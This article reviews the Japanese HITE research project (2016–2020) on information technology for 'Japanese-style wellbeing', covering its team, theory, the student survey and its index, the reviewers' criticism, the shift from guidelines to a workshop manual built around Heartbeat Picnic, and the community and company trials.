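# The HITE project on Japanese-style wellbeing and information technology

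## What the project set out to do, and who ran it

"Development and Dissemination of Information Technology Guidelines for Promoting Japanese-style Wellbeing" was a publicly funded research project that ran in Japan from November 2016 to March 2020. Its members wanted to help engineers design software and devices that support wellbeing, meaning a lasting good state of mind and life, not just momentary pleasure. They thought the existing guidance, most of it Western, focused too much on the individual and too little on relations between people. They planned to write their own guidelines but gave these up midway and produced a workshop manual instead. Hideyuki Ando, a computer scientist at Osaka University, led the project as principal investigator.

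### The programme that paid for it

The Research Institute of Science and Technology for Society (RISTEX), part of the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), funded the project. RISTEX funds work on concrete social problems to create new social and public value, according to a JST call for proposals (2018). In 2016 it opened a programme called Human-Information Technology Ecosystem (HITE), which closed on 31 March 2024 according to JST's *About HITE R&D Focus Area*. Japan's science ministry had explained the need for the programme in a notice of April 2016, which JST reprinted in *「人と情報のエコシステム」研究開発領域 中間評価用資料*, a file for the programme's mid-term evaluation. Officials expected robots, connected devices and artificial intelligence to make society richer and more efficient, but they also feared crime, accidents, breaches of privacy and a wider gap between rich and poor. They noted that developers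 often brought a technology into use without first hearing from the public, and that regulators stepped in only after something had gone wrong. HITE was meant to involve people from outside engineering much earlier so that technology and society could change together, which its managers called "co-evolution".

The programme's goal was a society in which people and information technology have *najimi*, an everyday Japanese word for the comfortable fit that comes with familiarity. The managers deliberately left the word undefined and asked each applicant to say what it meant. At the mid-term review, RISTEX's evaluation committee found the goal abstract and hard to grasp, as it recalled in JST's *「人と情報のエコシステム」研究開発領域 事後評価報告書* (2024), but it later credited the programme with making the idea more concrete. In the first round, HITE received 54 proposals for full projects, interviewed ten of the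 teams and accepted five, including Ando's.

### The people

Ando's (安藤) reports to the funder all have the project's Japanese name as their title, *日本的 Wellbeing を促進する情報技術のためのガイドラインの策定と普及*. The final report describes two groups.

Ando ran the technology group himself. It was responsible for the design guidelines, test devices and data analysis. Its members included Junji Watanabe and Aiko Murata of NTT Communication Science Laboratories, the research arm of a telecommunications company; Dominique Chen; and Kazuma Aoyama, a virtual reality researcher. Kyosuke Sakakura of Tokyo City University led the field-trial group, which was to write the assessment guidelines, run trials in communities, and organise the workshops, symposia and publications. Much of its work took place at Shiba no Ie, a neighbourhood meeting house in Tokyo's Minato ward. Akiko Kato, who worked there, joined the group.

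Ando led the project, according to both its page in JST's 2018 English booklet, *Human-Information Technology Ecosystem*, and Ando (2021), the entry for the final report in JST's project database. The leadership is easy to mistake because Watanabe and Chen, who were members of Ando's group, later became the project's best-known voices, and an interview with Chen in the same booklet attaches the letters "PI" to Watanabe's name. Watanabe had spent years studying touch and bodily sensation as means of communication. Chen had co-founded a software start-up, Dividual, and was a director of Commonsphere, a non-profit organisation concerned with Creative Commons licences; he became an associate professor at Waseda University in 2017. They supervised the translation that gave the project much of its vocabulary, and they wrote and spoke about the work for audiences well outside engineering.

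The field-trial group also included Tasuku Mizuno, a practising lawyer, and Naoto Ikegai, a researcher on legal systems, because the project hoped to fit its guidelines to existing law. Monsho Kamii, the head priest of the Buddhist temple Byodo-in, and Noboru Yasuda, an actor in Noh, the classical masked theatre, were outside collaborators. According to Ando's first-year report, they worked with the members on ideas from Japanese religion and the traditional performing arts that might correspond to wellbeing. Kamii was also to advise on the design guidelines and Yasuda on the assessment guidelines.

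The team was an unusual mix for an engineering project, but its scholarly expertise was limited. In JST's *「人と情報のエコシステム」研究開発領域 研究開発プロジェクト事後評価報告書* (2020), RISTEX's reviewers also judged that the project had brought in rather too few suitable specialists, and suggested that humanities scholars among the members could have reviewed the historical and philosophical debates.

### The ideas it started from

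The first borrowed idea was that wellbeing has several parts and that researchers can measure each of them. Older work on happiness often asked little more than whether people felt good or bad. The American psychologist Martin Seligman proposed five dimensions instead, usually known by the acronym PERMA:

- **P**, positive emotion: feeling joy, gratitude, hope and the like.
- **E**, engagement: being absorbed in what one is doing.
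- **R**, relationships: having good ties with other people.
- **M**, meaning: belonging to and serving something larger than oneself.
- **A**, accomplishment: achieving things and getting better at them.

A designer who measures only pleasure or absorption may count a mobile game as a success even if its players overspend and neglect their friends. With five scales, the designer could detect these harms.

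Ando's final report lists much the same five dimensions without using the acronym, but it describes the fourth more narrowly, as a sense of contributing to others. Two of the five then concern other people, which is hard to reconcile with what Chen said in a January 2017 interview in the JST booklet, that Western wellbeing is about enlarging an individual's happiness and starts from positive emotion. A weaker version of Chen's point is still defensible, since Seligman's model includes relationships but treats them as good things in one person's life. The project still had to show whether that difference was large enough to need a separate Japanese theory.

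The second idea was positive computing. Rafael Calvo, who directed a laboratory of that name at the University of Sydney, and Dorian Peters, a designer, introduced it in a 2014 MIT Press book. They proposed that engineers should treat psychological wellbeing as an aim of design, and draw on psychological research to decide what to build and how to judge it. Ando names two precursors in the reports: "calm technology", which stays in the background until someone needs it, and "affective computing", which deals with human emotion. Ando (2018) joined the two borrowed ideas in a research note, *Guidelines for Information Technology Promoting Wellbeing*. Psychologists were working on indexes of a good state of mind, and positive computing was an attempt to build these into technology. Ando looked for a method that works on the unconscious mind. In a basic experiment, Ando's laboratory had already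 presented information below the level of awareness and found that people's stress fell under certain conditions. The researchers measured stress with an enzyme in saliva and a standard questionnaire on workload.

The Japanese translation of Calvo and Peters's book came out in January 2017, two months after the project began, under a title that means roughly "the design theory of wellbeing". In an interview with Kubota (2026), *体感化・可視化から始まる、「わたしたち」のウェルビーイング*, Watanabe explained why he took on the translation. He felt that Japanese technology research leaned too far towards entertainment. He saw nothing wrong with surprising and amusing people, but said it left open what technology was for. When he read Calvo and Peters, he was shocked to find that researchers abroad were already working on an answer, and wondered what "we in Japan" were doing. He felt something close to a personal duty to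 bring the book to Japanese readers, and he calls it the turning point that led to his present research on wellbeing.

This is a memory from nearly a decade later, and people tend to remember their careers as more orderly than they were. But Chen's interview, from the month of publication, is consistent with it. Chen recalled that the chance to supervise the translation came just as HITE announced its call for proposals. The book and the project therefore developed at the same time, and the translators used their afterword to introduce the project to readers.

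Members met Calvo and Peters in person during a research trip from 27 February to 5 March 2017, along with researchers from a "calming technology" laboratory at Stanford University. They learned that in Australia mental health care was national policy and much of the effort went into spotting problems early. Ando writes in the first-year report that most of the work they saw was meant to bring people back from a bad state to their normal one, and little of it to lift them above normal. The members decided that the second aim mattered for Japanese-style wellbeing. It may, but Seligman and his colleagues launched positive psychology with the same aim, so it cannot be what makes an approach Japanese.

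### What the members thought was wrong

Ando's final report bases its case for a Japanese project on a weakness in Japanese engineering, but first describes the harms of recent technology. Social networks had helped people rise against oppressive governments in the Arab Spring, but had also helped terrorist groups recruit. Smartphones gave everyone access to information, but also led to stress from too much information, bullying in private chat groups and fatal accidents during risky selfies. Ando thought Japan was poorly placed to respond because its engineers had done best in fields with clear numerical targets, such as speed and efficiency. Work that started from human nature, where there may be no definite solution, was not highly regarded, and most of the debate about human-centred technology was happening abroad.

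The biggest frustration seems to have been that Silicon Valley firms, above all Apple and Google, were the ones applying Zen and Buddhist thought to information technology. Ando's reports call this a great lost opportunity for Japan.

For its claim about engineering, the final report cites one work by Chen and one by Toru Nishigaki, a scholar of information who advised HITE, so neither source is independent of HITE. Nishigaki did have first-hand experience. In the 1980s he worked for a time on Japan's "fifth generation" computer, a costly attempt at artificial intelligence, and in the JST booklet he blames its failure mainly on the pursuit of technical effort to the neglect of meaning and social influence. The claim about Zen has less support. Chen's one example in the same discussion is that Google set aside time for its employees to meditate, which is a way of looking after staff and weak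 evidence of how Google designs its products. Still, RISTEX's reviewers accepted the diagnosis in 2020 and thought the project's starting point sound.

### Five goals and three products

The project had five goals, which Ando's first-year and final reports give in almost the same words:

1. Redefine existing Western theories of wellbeing from the standpoint of Japanese culture, and write down a concept of "information technology that promotes Japanese-style wellbeing" together with criteria for assessing technology.
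2. Build a prototype that would stand as a symbol of such technology, using interfaces that Ando and others had already developed.
3. Test the prototype against those criteria for one to two years in communities where Sakakura was active.
4. Take the concept and the method of assessment to the public, companies and universities through workshops, symposia, books and papers.
5. Give the assessment real force, by reconciling it with existing law, making policy proposals and examining a system for reviewing and certifying technology.

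By the end, the members also promised three concrete products:

- prototypes, with a public open-source repository;
- published guidelines for designing and assessing information technology that serves Japanese-style wellbeing;
- a clear path towards making the guidelines a technical standard and setting up a body to certify products against them.

The third promise was only for a path to the standard and the certifying body, not for either one itself. Most of the plan still depended on the guidelines, because without criteria there would be nothing to test the prototype against and nothing for a certifying body to certify. The guidelines were intended for developers to follow directly, and ordinary users would benefit from what the developers made. The timetable was also tight, with version 1.0 of both the design and the assessment guidelines due for release by the end of March 2018, according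 to Ando's second-year report.

On 19 November 2016, Ando, Watanabe and Chen presented the plan to about 20 people at a conference at Keio University. The audience largely accepted the problem but said the answer was still abstract, which convinced the members that they needed a more definite method.

### Where AI came in

Artificial intelligence was one of several motives for the project, and none of the promised products was an AI system. Chen said in January 2017 that for some years he had watched researchers and companies abroad meet to publicly discuss the social risks of AI. He named OpenAI and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, and felt that Japan had to keep up. The first-year plan mentions possible visits to both, and to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Britain, but the meetings Ando later reported were with Calvo, Peters and the Stanford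 researchers.

In the second year, the members planned to take account of the AI development guidelines of Japan's communications ministry and the code of ethics of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. They would keep their own guidelines compatible with these where necessary, but give more weight to users' wellbeing. They also took part in Japanese workshops on *Ethically Aligned Design*, a document on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems from IEEE, the international engineers' association. Another HITE project, led by Arisa Ema, who researches technology and society, hosted the discussions, and Ando spoke there about wellbeing on 24 March 2018.

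## What "Japanese-style wellbeing" meant, and what the survey showed

Before the members could write guidelines for Japan, they had to explain why Western ones would not do. Ando, Watanabe and colleagues, in *Development of Information Technology Guidelines for Promoting Wellbeing in Japanese Culture*, tried to do so in 2017. Their short workshop paper relies on a distinction from cross-cultural psychology. In individualist cultures people see themselves mainly as separate persons with goals of their own, and in collectivist cultures mainly as members of a family, a workplace or some other group. The argument has three steps:

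1. Exercises from positive psychology, such as writing down things one is grateful for, work better in individualist cultures, which are mostly Western.
2. In a collectivist culture such as Japan's, a person's own wellbeing rests on a sense of contributing to the group.
3. Technology that supports wellbeing in Japan should therefore follow different design principles.

They were more cautious about the third step than the second, calling it "debatable" whether Western principles would carry over directly. On the second, they wrote that someone who cannot sense her contribution to her society will be much worse off, even if every personal part of her wellbeing is as high as it can be.

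### Whether the exercises work better in the West

Ando and colleagues described the first step as already known but cited no study for it, although some existed. *The Reciprocal Relationship Between Gratitude and Life Satisfaction* (2019) summarises three experiments on gratitude. In one, both Anglo-American and Asian American participants became more satisfied with their lives than a control group, but the Asian Americans gained less. Another found the same kind of gap between North Americans and South Koreans. In the third, which compared India, Taiwan and the United States, only the Americans felt more grateful than the controls after expressing gratitude.

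The gap may have more to do with gratitude than with positive psychology in general. According to *Individual Differences in the Affective Experience of Writing a Gratitude Letter* (2026), Americans and South Koreans gained about equally from acts of kindness, but Americans gained more from the gratitude exercise, possibly because giving thanks can also make people feel guilty and indebted.

Much larger studies have since appeared. *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of gratitude interventions on well-being across cultures* (Choi, Cha and colleagues, 2025) pooled 145 papers with 24,804 participants from 28 countries. On average, gratitude exercises raised wellbeing by 0.19 standard deviations, a small effect. The effect differed between countries, but the researchers found no significant evidence of what explained the differences.

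Coles, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *A multinational megastudy of the effects of gratitude practices on subjective well-being*, compared six gratitude exercises with three control tasks in an experiment with 10,696 people in 34 countries. Immediately afterwards, positive feelings rose by 0.37 standard deviations and life satisfaction by 0.12. The effects varied more between countries than between exercises. Their standard deviation across countries was between 0.10 and 0.19, depending on the outcome. Even if it were only 0.10 for life satisfaction, the effect would range from about −0.08 to 0.32 in 95% of countries, so the exercises may not improve life satisfaction in some places. Coles and colleagues would expect only positive feelings to improve in a country picked at random.

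The ranking of countries only partly fits the project's argument. In *Mega-study analyzes the impact of gratitude interventions*, Jones (2026) reported that the exercises worked especially well in Mexico and hardly at all in Norway. Paulo Boggio, one of the researchers, told Jones that they had little impact in Japan either. Ando and colleagues would have predicted the Japanese result. But cross-cultural psychologists usually class Mexico as fairly collectivist and Norway as individualist, so the project's argument would predict the opposite order for those two. Jones lists other influences: how strict a country's social norms are, how far people accept unequal power, and how religious they are. The most effective exercise was writing a message to someone and sending it. Boggio concluded from evidence across all 34 countries that social connection was central.

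Gratitude is also only one type of exercise. *Effectiveness of positive psychology interventions* (Carr et al., 2021) pooled studies of many types and found the biggest benefits among people in non-Western countries who had clinical problems and took longer programmes combining several exercises. The effect of region is hard to separate from those of illness and programme length, and trials outside the West have often been of low quality, so this result is not a good reason to reverse the premise. The premise was still much too broad. It fits some gratitude exercises in comparisons of Americans with East Asians, but current evidence does not support it as a rule about individualist and collectivist cultures.

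### Noh, linked verse and gardens

For the second step, Ando and colleagues turned to the Japanese arts. In "fantasy Noh", a type of play some 600 years old, a living person meets a ghost, and the two often fall into *kyowa*, a dialogue they build together. It gradually becomes hard to tell whose thoughts the audience is hearing, until both speakers disappear and only a description of the scenery is left. In *renku*, several poets compose a chain of verses, and nobody is clearly the author of the whole. Ando and colleagues saw the same blurring in everyday speech, where some Japanese words can mean either the speaker or the other person. *Jibun*, for example, normally means "oneself", but around Osaka it is also a casual "you".

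Their other main idea was *mitate*, seeing one thing as another. Carvers give the masks of the main Noh characters no clear emotion, so the audience has to imagine one. In the comparison the members cite, Japanese garden designers use few elements and leave visitors to find a meaning, while Chinese designers prefer a richer picture of nature. The members had applied *mitate* in Heartbeat Picnic, a workshop in which people hold a plain white box that vibrates with a heartbeat and come to treat the box as a heart.

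These examples explain the members' taste in design quite well, but they are weak evidence about what makes an office worker in Tokyo feel well. The contrast with English is also too sharp. Ando and colleagues wrote that English speakers never confuse "I" and "you", but a nurse may ask a patient "How are we feeling today?" *Kyowa* is also an odd model for a sense of contribution, because a person must be able to identify her own part in the result to feel that she has contributed, and in *kyowa* the parts merge.

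### From culture to technology

The members summed up what the cultural difference would mean for design in a table, reworded slightly here:

| | Individualist culture | Collectivist culture |
|---|---|---|
| **Approach** | Maximise each individual's wellbeing, and so make society well | Base individual wellbeing on a sense of contributing to how society is organised |
| **Means** | Provide answers for a purpose set in advance | Act as midwife to people's own questions |
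| **Medium** | Literal and verbal | Evocative and non-verbal |

A sleep app that sets a target of eight hours and displays a written score each morning fits the first column on all three counts. The members gave Heartbeat Picnic as an example for the second column because the participants have no set goal and the box gives them no words or symbols.

Ando and colleagues cautioned against treating the table as a choice between opposites. They said the two types complement each other, and described modern Japan as a mix of both and "certainly not a purely collectivist society". This makes their position more believable, but it also weakens the third step. If Japanese people need both types, and people elsewhere may too, the case for a separate Japanese guideline depends on how much the mix differs between Japan and elsewhere, which the paper does not estimate.

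The rows are also independent of each other. An app for finding volunteer work could give users a strong sense of contribution through plain text and fixed tasks, and a vibrating bracelet could help someone meditate alone. Even if Japan were thoroughly collectivist, that would not mean its technology should be non-verbal.

A later design project started from a very similar premise but built technology for people to use alone rather than for sharing. In *Promotion of Wellbeing in Japanese Culture using Positive Computing*, Schwaninger and Zhan also held that Western exercises may suit people from a collectivist background less well. They reviewed the literature and interviewed five students who had grown up in Japan and lived in Europe. Several of the students usually avoided asking for help because they did not want to bother anyone, and earlier research suggested that Japanese people may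 even feel guilty about receiving support. Schwaninger and Zhan therefore designed a self-help app with gratitude and humour exercises that people could do without troubling others. They kept gratitude despite the mixed evidence, noting one study in which it had helped Japanese workers.

### Three elements from a two-day retreat

The members still needed to state what Japanese-style wellbeing consisted of. They did this on 17 and 18 August 2017 at the Yamaguchi Center for Arts and Media, in western Japan, at a retreat meant to produce version 1.0 of the guidelines. They began by accepting that wellbeing differs from person to person. Each member then put forward what he or she thought belonged to it, and together they sorted the ideas into groups and discussed what the ideas in each group had in common. They ended with three elements:

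- **autonomy** (*jiritsusei*);
- **consideration for others** (*omoiyari*);
- **acceptance** (*ukeire*).

Ando's second-year report says the members reached a broad shared understanding of the elements, but it doesn't formally define them. One theme at the retreat was how people might better accept the death of someone close to them, which gives an idea of what the members meant by acceptance.

Sorting ideas in this way is a sensible start to a design project, but it is a limited way to discover what wellbeing means in Japan, because all the ideas came from a small group of people who had already joined a project on Japanese-style wellbeing. Autonomy is also a surprising item on the list, since it is a standard part of Western theories and Ando and colleagues had included it among the general components of wellbeing a few months earlier. Consideration for others fits the 2017 argument best.

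### What 1,284 people said

For about a year and a half, project members also surveyed people outside the team at Waseda, Keio, Osaka and other universities, asking each person to name three sources of wellbeing "for me". In 2017 they had planned to ask students, working adults and older people, but the 1,284 people who had answered by the time of Ando's third-year report were mostly Japanese students aged 18 to 24. NTT later drew on the survey to draft a set of cards.

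The researchers put each answer into one of three categories. Individual sources concern only the person and score 1 point. Relational sources concern ties with other people and score 2. Transcendent sources reach beyond both, to the wider world, and score 3. The sum of a person's three scores is the Transcendence Index, which runs from 3 to 9. Someone who names sleep, music and friends scores 1 + 1 + 2 = 4.

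The reports give the share of people at each of the three lowest scores. The combinations follow from the arithmetic:

| Score | Possible combinations | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | three individual | 37.2% |
| 4 | two individual, one relational | 42.9% |
| 5 | one individual, two relational; or two individual, one transcendent | 12.6% |
| 6 to 9 | all others | 7.3% |

Everyone who scored 3 or 4, 80.1% of the sample, named at least two individual sources. Some of those who scored 5 did too, so the share of respondents who named at least two is between 80.1% and 92.7%. Of all the sources respondents named, between 70% and 77% were individual.

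More than a third of the respondents did not mention another person, a community or anything else beyond themselves in any of their three answers, which does not fit well with the idea that Japanese people base their wellbeing on the group.

The theory can be defended in several ways. The respondents were young, and parents or retired people might answer differently. The words "for me" may have made people more likely to name private pleasures. People may also leave out what they take for granted. A student with a close family, for example, might think to name it only after losing it, and Ando and colleagues had written mainly about the harm done when a sense of contribution is missing. The 62.8% who scored 4 or more did name at least one source beyond themselves. These are reasons to doubt that the survey measured collectivism properly, but they do not make it evidence for collectivism.

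The survey's main weakness is that it had no comparison group. If 60% of British or American students had scored 3 on the same question, the Japanese figure of 37.2% would look strikingly relational, but if only 20% had, Japan would look like the more individualist country. Ando wrote in the third-year report that the team was considering comparing countries through an online crowdsourcing service, but the final report has only the Japanese figures.

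The index also has problems, one of which is that it can give the same score to quite different people. Someone who named sleep, friends and family would score 5, as would someone who named sleep, music and the good of the planet. The index counts one transcendent source as much as three individual ones, and the reports do not justify those weights. They also do not say how often two researchers, working separately, put the same answer in the same category. Such agreement matters because an answer like "good food" may mean a meal alone or dinner with friends.

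### Whether a higher score is better

Ando's team did not read the low scores as a sign that its theory was wrong. The third-year report suggests that a person with a score of 3 may find it hard to build cooperative relations with others. Ando thought that education might move people from self-centred sources of wellbeing towards social ones. The final report suggests that raising the score through a change of awareness could help improve lasting wellbeing.

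The survey cannot support this. The reports do not compare the scores with how well people felt or got on with others, so there is no evidence that those who scored 3 were worse off. A student who names sleep, exercise and music may have excellent friendships but be short of sleep.

The reading also conflicts with the project's own principles. In the same final report, Ando writes that people experience wellbeing differently and that what matters is whether they can decide for themselves what it is. If so, a student who has thought about it and names three individual sources hasn't made a mistake that a teacher should correct. The team could have used the index only to describe people, or to start a conversation about what they had left out. Once a higher score becomes the goal, the researchers have already decided part of what wellbeing is.

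According to the third-year report, the team built the three categories in line with the three elements from the retreat. This suggests that individual sources correspond to autonomy, relational ones to consideration and transcendent ones to acceptance. If so, the index gives the fewest points to autonomy, even though the members listed it first.

### The reviewers' criticism

RISTEX's reviewers, who gave the project a qualified pass in July 2020, were unconvinced by its account of what was Japanese about Japanese-style wellbeing. They pointed out that the three elements were hypotheses the members had fixed fairly early. They thought the members should have revised these hypotheses, using either the workshop results or the help of scholars who knew the history and philosophy. The reviewers suspected that the failure to do so was why the account had turned out rather ordinary, with little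 that was new.

The criticism seems fair, and the survey strengthens it. With three answers from each of 1,284 people, the team had more than 3,800 statements about wellbeing from outside the project. It could have sorted them from scratch, as the members had sorted their own ideas at the retreat, and checked whether autonomy, consideration and acceptance came up again. Instead, it fitted the answers to categories based on those three elements, which left little chance of finding out if they were wrong.

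The reviewers also thought that the project had concentrated on extracting components and paid little attention to wellbeing as a whole. Ando's own final report makes a similar point. Its closing note argues that the parts of wellbeing affect one another in ways too complicated for the Western method of taking things apart and rebuilding them, and that Japanese people are good at grasping the whole. The note's example is a type of painting of Kyoto in which the artist draws bridges, clothes and footwear in fine detail but covers most of the city with clouds, leaving the viewer to move between the details and the whole. The note also traces Japanese-style wellbeing to a history of natural disasters, from which people learned to keep things going by changing them, and to networks with so many layers that when one tie breaks, another holds.

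Some of this is appealing, but the claim that an entire nation is good at seeing wholes needs evidence, and the note's only evidence is the painting and the views of experts the project had consulted. The claim is also hard to reconcile with a project that had reduced wellbeing to three elements and a score.

The reviewers called the Japanese angle an important contribution to HITE, and said it had influenced the programme's symposium and its call for joint research with Britain. They wanted the project to examine the idea more deeply, and one of their recommendations was comparative research with other countries.

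## Why the guidelines became a workshop manual

The members went to their August 2017 retreat to write version 1.0 of the guidelines, but they began to move away from them there. A few months earlier, Ando and colleagues had still planned fairly conventional documents. They pointed to the existing technical guidelines for iPhone apps and for the Oculus Rift, a virtual reality headset. Theirs would cover social networks, games, virtual reality and devices that people touch.

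At the retreat, the members decided that telling developers what to do would conflict with autonomy, one of the three elements they had just chosen. Ando explains in the second-year report that they decided to collect "scenarios" instead, each describing how a particular app or device could make the most of the three elements for particular people in a particular place. Developers would draw their own lessons from these scenarios.

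The members held workshops to gather scenarios, but Ando reported at the end of the second year that they were struggling to get constructive ones. Six weeks after the deadline for version 1.0 of the guidelines, some of the members met to discuss the structure of a workshop manual. Version 2.0 was due in March 2019, but Ando's third-year report records the publication of the manual under that heading instead.

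### The argument against rules

Ando gives the reasons of principle in the final report. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People experience wellbeing differently, so what matters is whether they can decide for themselves what it is.
2. If a machine hands people ready answers, they no longer have to think, and may end up obeying it blindly and depending on it.
3. Technology should therefore prompt people, in moderation, to keep asking consciously what things mean to them.
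4. General guidelines could easily impose an answer, so they are the wrong tool.
5. People need a method for working out their own wellbeing, something like a do-it-yourself kit.

RISTEX's reviewers described the new position as "each-individual-centred design", in contrast to "human-centred design", which starts from what users in general need. Watanabe still held this position in January 2026, when he wrote in slides for a talk, *センシング・解析技術は、Well-beingの評価・可視化に近づけるのか*, that ways of living well differ from person to person and that products and services should help each person live well in their own way.

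The first step is plausible, but the fourth doesn't follow from it. A rule can protect people's freedom to decide without defining wellbeing for them. For example, a rule that users must be able to switch off notifications helps both someone who wants to meditate and someone who wants to finish a novel. People with different ideas of a good life can also agree on harms. Ando's own list of harms included bullying in private chat groups and overspending on mobile games. A rule against tricking players into spending more would only require people to agree that such tricks are harmful.

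The second step is about people who use machines, whereas the guidelines were for people who build them. An engineer using a checklist is not obeying a machine, and one of its questions could be whether the product does too much of the user's thinking. The third step is already a general and quite demanding guideline for technology.

The worry about imposed answers applies more strongly to the certification system the project originally hoped for, because a company that had passed the test might well stop asking how its customers were doing. That is a reason to be careful with certificates, but the project could still have given developers written advice.

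### The checklist that Calvo and Peters offer

Rafael Calvo and Dorian Peters, whose book was the project's starting point, combine rules with workshops. Positive Computing's *Wellbeing Supportive Design Toolkit* is free and meant for teams that make technology. It has a checklist of 15 rules of thumb for spotting features that may hinder users' wellbeing, with 30 examples of how to apply them in specific contexts. It also includes cards and a two-hour workshop that a small team can run without a facilitator.

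The toolkit avoids the problem of individual differences by focusing on psychological needs that people are thought to share, usually listed as autonomy, competence and relatedness. For example, a calendar app that makes it awkward to refuse an invitation frustrates autonomy, regardless of what the user would rather do. Five questionnaires measure how far a technology satisfies or frustrates these needs, from the decision to adopt it to its effect on the person's life. Peters, Calvo and the psychologist Richard Ryan published them in 2018, while the Japanese project was still running.

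More than 100 designers and researchers have tried out the toolkit, and Imperial College London uses the workshop in its training on responsible design. Designers can evidently work with a general checklist, but their feedback cannot show whether the people who use their products end up better off. Ando's team could also have objected that the needs came from the kind of Western psychology it found too focused on the individual, and then added items of its own. That would have been close to what Ando and colleagues proposed in 2017, which was to adapt the known components of wellbeing to collectivist cultures.

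### Influence that people do not notice

The argument for conscious questioning also fits badly with some of Ando's other research, including the experiment on frustration in decision making, in which information presented below awareness lowered people's stress. The researchers' poster on it won a best poster award at the Augmented Human conference in March 2017. The reports do not give the number of participants, the size of the effect or the conditions under which it appeared, so it is hard to judge how strong the evidence is.

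Ando went further under a separate grant from April 2018 to March 2021. According to the grant's entry in KAKEN, Japan's database of publicly funded research, the aim was to present information so that people felt they had realised it themselves. The team made an artificial inner voice by imitating how a speaker's own voice sounds inside the head. By playing it to people who were counting, the researchers could steer the number those people reached.

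Such technology could be benign. A person might choose it knowingly, as one sets an alarm clock, and be glad not to think about every small decision. But someone who mistakes a machine's suggestion for her own idea is no longer deciding for herself, and she cannot question an influence she has not noticed. A general rule would help here, for example that people must agree in advance and can stop at any time. The members were aware of the danger, since Ando wrote in the first-year report that they recognized someone would have to guard their methods against misuse.

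### Heartbeat Picnic

In Heartbeat Picnic, by contrast, participants can see and feel exactly what the technology does. The workshop is older than the project. Ando and colleagues list sessions at a Tokyo design museum in 2010 and at the Ars Electronica exhibition in Linz, Austria, in 2011. The equipment, which fits in a picnic bag, consists of a stethoscope, a control circuit and a white box with a vibrating speaker inside. A typical session has four stages:

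1. Each participant holds the stethoscope to their chest with one hand and the box in the other. The circuit turns the sound of the heartbeat into vibration, so the participant both hears the heart and feels it beating in their palm.
2. Participants swap boxes and compare other people's heartbeats with their own.
3. They walk or run about, usually outdoors, and feel the rhythm change.
4. They record their heartbeats in the boxes, which then go on beating independently of their bodies.

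Some participants grew fond of their own box and felt affinity and kindness when they held someone else's. One woman said that the only other time she had felt another person's heartbeat was when she was pregnant. Ando and colleagues concluded that the box led people to ask questions such as "What's life?" without words, and that it created empathy, which connected them with others.

These striking comments are a selection. Ando and colleagues did not report how many people felt little, or whether anyone treated others differently afterwards. They limited their claim about evocative experiences to collectivist cultures, where they had run most of the sessions. The Linz exhibition gave them a chance to compare, but they reported no difference between Austrian and Japanese visitors.

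*HeartSway* (2026) found similar reactions when people lay in a hammock outdoors and felt the heartbeat of an unknown previous user. They became curious about this stranger and felt empathy, and several called the vibration reassuring or comforting. They also said lying back in peaceful surroundings added to the effect. A picnic with friendly strangers may add to it too, and only a comparison with some other shared activity could show how much the heartbeat itself contributes.

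The HITE project made the boxes sturdier and easier to handle, and had about 50 by the end. For a public science event in November 2018, the team built a wireless version that many people could use at once. The team also made a device for mourning that lets a visitor feel a dead person's recorded heartbeat alongside their own. More than 200 people tried the device over two days in February 2018. Buddhist and Shinto practitioners who discussed it at a research meeting mostly liked it.

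### What is in the manual

The "Workshop Manual for a Life of Well-being" uses Heartbeat Picnic as an icebreaker. Its structure comes from Theory U, a method for group change by Otto Scharmer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Scharmer pictures a group moving down one side of a U as it lets go of its usual ways of thinking. At the bottom, people ask what really matters to them, and on the way up they turn their answers into something they can try out. Ando's team chose this method because ordinary hackathons, in which teams develop ideas against the clock, tend to focus on efficiency and money.

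Watanabe (2020), in *Imagination of Collectiveness Improves Our Well-being*, described the exercises in order:

1. **Heartbeat Picnic.** Participants stop judging things as good or bad and pay attention to what they can feel.
2. **Partiality map and pain map.** Each person puts their likes and dislikes into words and hears how different other people's are.
3. **Three categories.** The group sorts what has come up under "I", "we/society" and "universe", much as the researchers sorted the survey answers.
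4. **Vision boot camp.** Participants exchange feedback many times in quick succession to find a direction for their ideas.
5. **Four-frame storyboard.** Four people draw one panel each of a comic strip, so the story goes somewhere none of them had planned.
6. **Future world chowder.** People discuss whether the ideas are feasible, in groups whose members keep changing.

The manual's scenarios range from friction at home to product development. A family arguing about phones at dinner, for instance, would find out what each member wanted from the meal before listing rules, blocking apps or looking for any other solution. Watanabe contrasted this approach with starting from a problem and trying to solve it as efficiently as possible.

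The manual is still a set of instructions, but for running a discussion. It also has some theory built in, because it gives participants the three categories of wellbeing in advance. And it includes the results of the student survey, which Watanabe misremembered in the same interview. About two thirds of the students who had not given three "I" answers had named exactly one "we/society" factor, but he said most of them had named more than one.

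### The trials

The manual grew out of five sessions at the Shiba no Ie community house between March 2017 and January 2018. About 25 people came to the first and discussed whether smartphones, messaging and AI would make their neighbourhood happier. About 15 took part in a Heartbeat Picnic in May. In July, participants listed the components of their own wellbeing and presented them to one another, and in November groups of about four turned such lists into comic strips. In the last session, participants drew the maps of likes and pains. According to Ando's final report, these maps made it easier to produce scenarios.

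Each session lasted two hours, so the trials at Shiba no Ie took ten hours in total. According to the final report, the heartbeat device was used in all five workshops, but the descriptions of individual sessions mention it only for the Heartbeat Picnic.

The team ran trials with companies at FabCafe MTRL, a workshop space in Shibuya, Tokyo. They held a day-long event with about 40 people in October 2018, then six sessions called "Wellbeing Dojo" between May and November 2019. People from web design and business support came to the first session and talked about how they worked. The second drew mostly employees of an electrical manufacturer, who wanted to know what wellbeing could mean for a company. Later groups included people from restaurant businesses, students and makers of digital content. For the restaurant group, the team devised a "wellbeing model canvas", a tool for turning an idea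 into a business model.

Many of these discussions were about the participants' own working lives. That may be worthwhile in itself, and it could also improve products. On a first-year visit to Kamiyama, a rural town that had attracted technology firms, the team came to think that developers' wellbeing and surroundings affected the quality of what they built. They also noticed that in a small community, farmers and older people could easily join a project from the start. A workshop attended only by employees does not include such users. If wellbeing differs from person to person, employees cannot find out what their customers want by asking themselves.

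Ando concluded from the company sessions that the manual could lead to smooth discussion and concrete proposals. The team evidently had some grounds for this, since it watched the sessions and kept visual records, but it did not report measuring participants' wellbeing before and after or comparing the sessions with ordinary brainstorming. The team had also planned to vary the content of the workshops and the age and sex of the participants, then analyse the differences, but the final report contains no such analysis.

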